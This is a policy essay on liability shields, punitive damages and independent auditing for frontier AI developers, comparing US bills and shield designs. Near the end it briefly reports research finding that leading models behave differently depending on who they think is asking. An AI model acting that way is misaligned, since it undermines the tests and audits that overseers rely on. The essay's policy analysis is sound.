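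A framework would still be important evidence under this bill. In deciding whether a model was defective, courts would have to consider the developer's safeguards and whether its testing was rigorous and independent enough. They would also look at whether it had documented any decision to release a model despite known risks. A developer would have to keep its test results and related records for at least six years after releasing a model. If it could not produce any of these records, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case.

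In *Maddox*, Nissan had discarded its development records, and the plaintiff bore the consequences. The model bill would let a court hold missing records against the company instead. This would also address the fear that developers will write less down, which is one of the better arguments for a punitive-damages shield. Lawyers could still encourage vague wording, but keeping no records would become risky.

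In a separate one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies.

### Federal drafts since the Hugging Face breach

Several federal proposals since September 2026 would also expand developers' liability. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

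Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on October 7 called the CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. It would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer when its agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). If more victims won compensation, the economists' case for punitive damages would weaken, because it depends on how often developers avoid paying.

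The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines regulation with liability. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models, which would have to meet government standards. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy is its only Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

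In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that "the companies write their own rules" and wants safety never to depend on "a company's promise." A shield based on a developer's own framework would conflict with that aim. But if the SAFE AI Act passed, its government standards would give legislators a firmer basis for a shield. The sponsors would also let states adopt stronger protections.

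Anthropic took a different approach in the draft bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published on October 16. Outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.

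The draft would override state laws that govern frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Those laws now require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and that duty would disappear unless a federal law recreated it. Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could obstruct some suits that ask for a court order, as LASST's suit against OpenAI does, but a suit for damages after a disaster doesn't ask a court to suspend a model. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

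According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies but also override state AI laws. The override's effect on punitive damages would depend on whether "state AI laws" included ordinary tort law, and courts may hesitate to assume that it did. In *Silkwood* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal control of nuclear safety did not by itself prevent a state from allowing punitive damages. If Congress wanted to bar punitive damages for AI developers, it would be wise to do so expressly.

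The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Who would gain from a punitive-damages shield

The table compares the proposals with the clearest terms on liability.

| Proposal | Effect of meeting its standard | Punitive damages | State tort law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Bars liability for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Barred only where compensation is barred | Changes Illinois law |
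| Ball's plan | Bars tort liability for misuse by users, unless the developer was reckless | Barred only where compensation is barred | Depends on who enacts it |
| RISE Act | Bars liability for errors in professional use, unless reckless or willful | Barred only where compensation is barred | Overrides claims that its immunity covers |
| AI LEAD Act | Counts as evidence | Not mentioned | Overrides only conflicting law |
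| Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill | Does not by itself defeat liability | Not mentioned | Leaves other claims in place |

None of these proposals would bar only punitive damages, and no one seems to have sponsored such a shield for frontier developers yet. The closest examples are still the Connecticut and Texas laws on data breaches.

One reason may be that developers would usually gain more from immunity. Suppose that, of every five developers liable for disasters like the convention-center attack, juries found four negligent and one reckless. SB 3444 would save each developer an average of $1.2 billion in compensation (80% of $1.5 billion), while a punitive-damages shield would save an average of $300 million (20% of $1.5 billion). Because compensation and punitive damages are equal in this example, the shield would be worth more to developers only if juries found recklessness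 more than half the time.

The shield would still help a careful developer that feared a jury might wrongly find it reckless. It would help even more if the developer had been reckless but had followed its framework. Anthropic's stated objection to SB 3444 is that it would protect developers from "all liability." That objection would not apply to a shield that left developers liable for compensatory damages, so Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 doesn't show whether it would oppose a narrower bill.

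A shield could also help some victims. Suppose a developer can pay $10 billion and has caused $8 billion in losses. The first families to win in court collect $2 billion for their losses and $6 billion in punitive damages. That leaves $2 billion for the other victims, who have lost $6 billion. With a shield, all of the victims could recover their full losses. The shield helps in this way only if the first families would otherwise collect before the developer goes bankrupt, because punitive damages are generally paid after ordinary claims in a bankruptcy liquidation.

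When a developer can pay every claim, a shield from punitive damages would leave victims of recklessness without the punitive award and with less bargaining power in settlement talks. Victims of negligence would lose much less, since they could rarely have won punitive damages anyway, and they would be far better off than under SB 3444.

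## Which conditions a punitive-damages shield would need

Two objections to a shield for developers that follow their own safety frameworks are partly right, but neither rules out a useful shield. Most states allow punitive damages only for recklessness or worse, so a shield with an exception for recklessness seems to protect only developers that would not have faced punitive damages anyway. A shield without that exception protects developers that knowingly ran a terrible risk.

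### What a shield with an exception would do

If the exception copies the state's definition of recklessness, the legal standard stays the same. Lawsuits could still go differently, because a developer that was not reckless may settle to avoid the risk that a jury will decide it was.

A statute could require the judge to decide before trial whether the plaintiffs have specific evidence that a senior person at the developer knew of the danger, and to dismiss the punitive-damages claim if they don't. In the version of the convention-center attack where nobody had noticed the gap in the test, the judge would probably dismiss the claim. But the families would need to search the company's messages before the judge could fairly rule, so the developer would still face that search even if it avoided a trial over punitive damages.

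A heavier burden of proof would add less. If jurors think it 60% likely that the chief executive understood the biologists' memo, that meets the "more likely than not" standard but not the "clear and convincing evidence" standard. Many states already require clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, so a shield there would have to require more, such as the proof beyond a reasonable doubt used in criminal trials.

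A shield could greatly reduce settlements. Suppose the families have a 60% chance of proving that the developer owes them $1.5 billion and, if they do, a 30% chance of winning another $1.5 billion in punitive damages. On average they would win $1.17 billion at trial, which is less than they lost. If the shield cut the 30% to 10%, the average would fall to $990 million, and the developer could expect to settle for about $180 million less. That would help a careful developer that would otherwise pay to avoid a jury's mistake, but at the families' expense.

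The exception can also be narrower than the state's own grounds for punitive damages. If developers lost the shield only when they actually knew of the risk, the law would change in Arkansas and in any state that allows punitive damages for gross negligence without that knowledge. By contrast, the exception in Connecticut's data-breach law covers gross negligence.

### What a shield without an exception would cost

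A shield with no exception for recklessness would protect a reckless developer only if that developer met the shield's conditions. The harm from omitting the exception therefore depends on how easily a reckless developer could meet them.

Suppose 100 developers followed their frameworks but are each liable for a disaster, and 20 of them were reckless. Juries would impose punitive damages on 80% of the reckless developers and, by mistake, on 10% of the 80 careful ones. A shield with no conditions would prevent all 24 awards, of which 16 are deserved and 8 are mistaken. If the legislature adds conditions that every careful developer can meet but only 5 of the reckless ones can, the shield would still prevent the 8 mistaken awards but only 4 of the 16 deserved ones.

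Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why the vaccine law can work without an exception for recklessness. A reckless manufacturer would have much more trouble meeting that law's conditions than a reckless AI developer would have following its own framework.

### Five designs

A legislature could give a developer's compliance any of five effects:

1. **Complete bar.** A developer that followed its framework owes no punitive damages, whatever else it did.
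2. **Bar with exceptions.** The bar lifts if the plaintiff proves a fact on a fixed list. Suppose the list has two: the company hid or misstated material safety information, or a senior person knew that the tests could miss the danger that caused the harm.
3. **Rebuttable presumption.** The court presumes that the developer does not deserve punishment, but the plaintiff can overcome this with any clear and convincing evidence of conscious disregard.
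4. **Lower cap.** The jury may punish the developer, but by no more than half the compensation.
5. **Mitigating evidence.** The jury must hear about the developer's compliance and may give it whatever weight it likes.

The table shows what the developer in the convention-center example would owe in punitive damages, on top of $1.5 billion in compensation. The amounts are for a state that allows punitive damages only for conscious disregard, and a jury that follows the law and awards another $1.5 billion whenever it can.

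| Design | Nobody noticed the gap in the test | Leaders ignored the memo | Leaders raised the threshold to beat a competitor | Executive skipped the test and the company lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bar | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
| Bar with exceptions | Nothing | $1.5 billion | Probably nothing | $1.5 billion |
| Rebuttable presumption | Nothing | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
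| Lower cap | Nothing | $750 million | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
| Mitigating evidence | Nothing | Up to $1.5 billion | Up to $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Under each design, the developer that skipped the test gets no protection because it broke its framework. The developer that raised its threshold would be protected under each design if its leaders had made the change because of sound new research, since they would not have disregarded the danger.

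The raised threshold shows the weakness of a fixed list of exceptions. The test worked, the model scored 68, and the company published the new threshold, so neither exception clearly applies. The presumption handles this case better because the families can use any evidence about the leaders' motives, but it is less predictable. In states where plaintiffs already need clear and convincing evidence, it would mostly encourage judges to dismiss weak claims early.

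The first column changes if a jury might make a mistake. A cap would limit a wrongful award against the honest developer to $750 million, while the mitigating-evidence rule would leave the developer exposed to the full $1.5 billion. But the cap would also halve deserved punishment. The mitigating-evidence rule is close to what Montana's highest court required in the infant-seat case, and would change little except where judges now keep such evidence from the jury.

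### Conditions on the standard

Any of the first four designs would work better if a reckless developer had trouble qualifying. One way to do this is to have someone other than the developer set or approve the standard, so that the developer can't choose a threshold its models will never reach. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers.

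An outside standard could go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that traditional standards change over years while AI changes within months, so a developer might have to keep running an old test to stay protected. The best objection to using an outside standard is that an industry body would write lenient rules for all its members. For a body that oversees auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the government approve its standards and that people from outside the AI and auditing industries be substantially represented on its board. A body that sets safety thresholds would need the same safeguards.

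Six companies recently promised the White House that they would have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Internal standards would be too weak to meet this condition.

A shield could also require an independent audit, so that the developer is not the only judge of its own compliance. Audits take time and give outsiders access to valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They would have findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under a shield with this rule, a developer that removed a safeguard after a favorable audit would lose its protection.

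The main danger is a shallow audit. Brundage and colleagues say that giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for any shield is strongest where users knowingly misuse a model in ways that even the best practices could not plausibly prevent. The convention-center attackers did misuse the model, but a better test might have led the developer to stop them.

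A court should also use the version of the framework that was in force before the developer first tested the model. Fixing the version just before release would be too late, since the leaders who raised their threshold from 60 to 75 did so a month before release. Many scientists do something similar, called preregistration, in which they write down what will count as success before they see any results. Brundage and colleagues suggest preregistration for AI audits.

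The objection is that this penalizes learning, because a developer that corrects a real mistake in its threshold loses its protection for that model. But the developer could still release the model and explain its reasons for the change to a jury. An outside body could also approve the change if the evidence was good. A developer should never lose its protection for making its framework stricter.

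### Conditions on what the developer learns

The shield could require a developer to give its material test results, including those that count against a release, to the auditor or a public agency. A reviewer with no launch date to meet would then see the score of 68. If the developer reported a false score, it would be on record if victims later needed to prove fraud. Full publication would be risky because the questions and answers in a biological test may help an attacker.

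An accurate result can still mislead, as it did in the memo case, so the developer should also have to disclose serious doubts about its tests. Managers might respond by discouraging staff from writing those doubts down. Interviewing staff would help auditors learn of doubts that were never recorded. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

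The developer should also have a duty to act on dangers it learns about after release. Suppose outside researchers show in March that a released model helps novices fix failed steps in making a toxin. The developer confirms this, does nothing, and an attack follows in June. A shield that depended only on compliance on the day of release would still protect the developer.

This duty would require constant monitoring, and a false alarm could interrupt a service that many people rely on. A developer that has let the public download its model weights may be unable to withdraw the model. The best objection is that a developer could avoid the duty by not looking for dangers, as with the RISE Act's 30-day rule. Requiring a set amount of monitoring would reduce the incentive not to look, without making the developer responsible for every danger it might have found.

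Finally, the shield should not apply if senior staff knew the tests were inadequate. Georgia and Kentucky judges already recognize this exception, and it is the one that matters in the memo case. It slows lawsuits because the families need to find out who knew what, so developers lose some of the early certainty they want from a shield.

Developers can object that every test has known flaws. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who they think is asking. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's leader told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field." If general knowledge of such flaws were enough to lose the shield, no developer would qualify for it. The exception should therefore apply only when there was a specific warning about the danger that later caused the harm, and leaders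 went ahead without a serious answer to it. That would cover the executives who ignored the memo, but not executives who had asked other biologists and received a reasoned reply.

Adding conditions gives the two sides more facts to dispute before trial. A legislature can limit these disputes by borrowing the vaccine law's rule that only breaches related to the injury matter.

### Whether auditors paid by the developer can be trusted

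A shield would make a favorable audit much more valuable. In the convention-center example, a favorable audit could save the developer $1.5 billion, which would give it a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, India, where certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The state could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of these plants in a two-year experiment. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably weren't taking the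 measurements.

For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Another agency made surprise visits to recheck a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Audit firms working under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

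The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues caution that other industries may differ. AI audits are also harder to recheck than pollution readings, which a second team can repeat in the same place, because experts may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Even so, the results suggest a weakness in Illinois's rules on auditors' finances, which do not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

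Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds continued under outside auditors, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting companies certify themselves.

Auditors of frontier AI developers have very few potential clients. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. To stay within 10%, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten clients paying equal fees. Only about a dozen developers have published frameworks, so if each hired one auditor, the market could support just one such firm. Auditors would have to earn most of their money elsewhere, or the rule would have to be looser.

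The White House commitments do not resolve these problems. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but Stan reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the underlying accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

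Auditors can lose their independence even if their pay doesn't change. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the company's own risk staff. That would help them find the biologists who wrote the memo. But Chiodo warns that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticize them. Some evaluators are suspected of the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes.

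A legislature could follow the Gujarat experiment by charging every developer a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second team repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers or funds run by regulators could also pay the auditors, but recommend none yet because evidence on the alternatives is limited.

Making auditors liable for bad audits would give them another reason to be careful. But they have far less money than developers and might refuse to examine the most dangerous models. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the NTIA, a federal agency that advises on technology policy, cites a warning about "liability-washing," in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. A punitive-damages shield limits that danger because the developer remains liable for compensatory damages.

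Even an honest auditor can miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say the top two are not yet feasible. Victims should therefore be able to prove fraud even after a favorable audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, also says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety processes but do not replace them.

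### Whether enough auditors exist

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had about 15 to 20. The figures for METR and Apollo are approximate and have probably changed.

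Demand for independent AI auditors is growing quickly. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). A national law with the same requirements, applied to twelve developers with one covered model each, would require 12 audits and 36 evaluations a year. If each took eight people three months, the work would occupy 96 people full time. That is a large share of the few hundred available, many of whom work for governments, and developers would want to hire the same people.

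Auditors are also short of particular skills, which staff counts don't show. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Large accounting and security firms could supply people who know how to run an audit, but few of those people would know enough laboratory biology to spot the gap in the convention-center test.

California has begun to build a profession of AI safety evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for the organizations that would verify AI safety and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. When Illinois legislators passed SB 315, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that roughly a year and a half was left to build up auditing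 expertise, of which about 13 months now remain.

If the shield took effect before enough auditors were ready, developers would complain that they could not qualify, which would put pressure on the state to approve weak auditors. A legislature could avoid this by delaying the shield until an oversight body had accredited enough auditors. Until then, juries could treat compliance as mitigating evidence, even without an audit.
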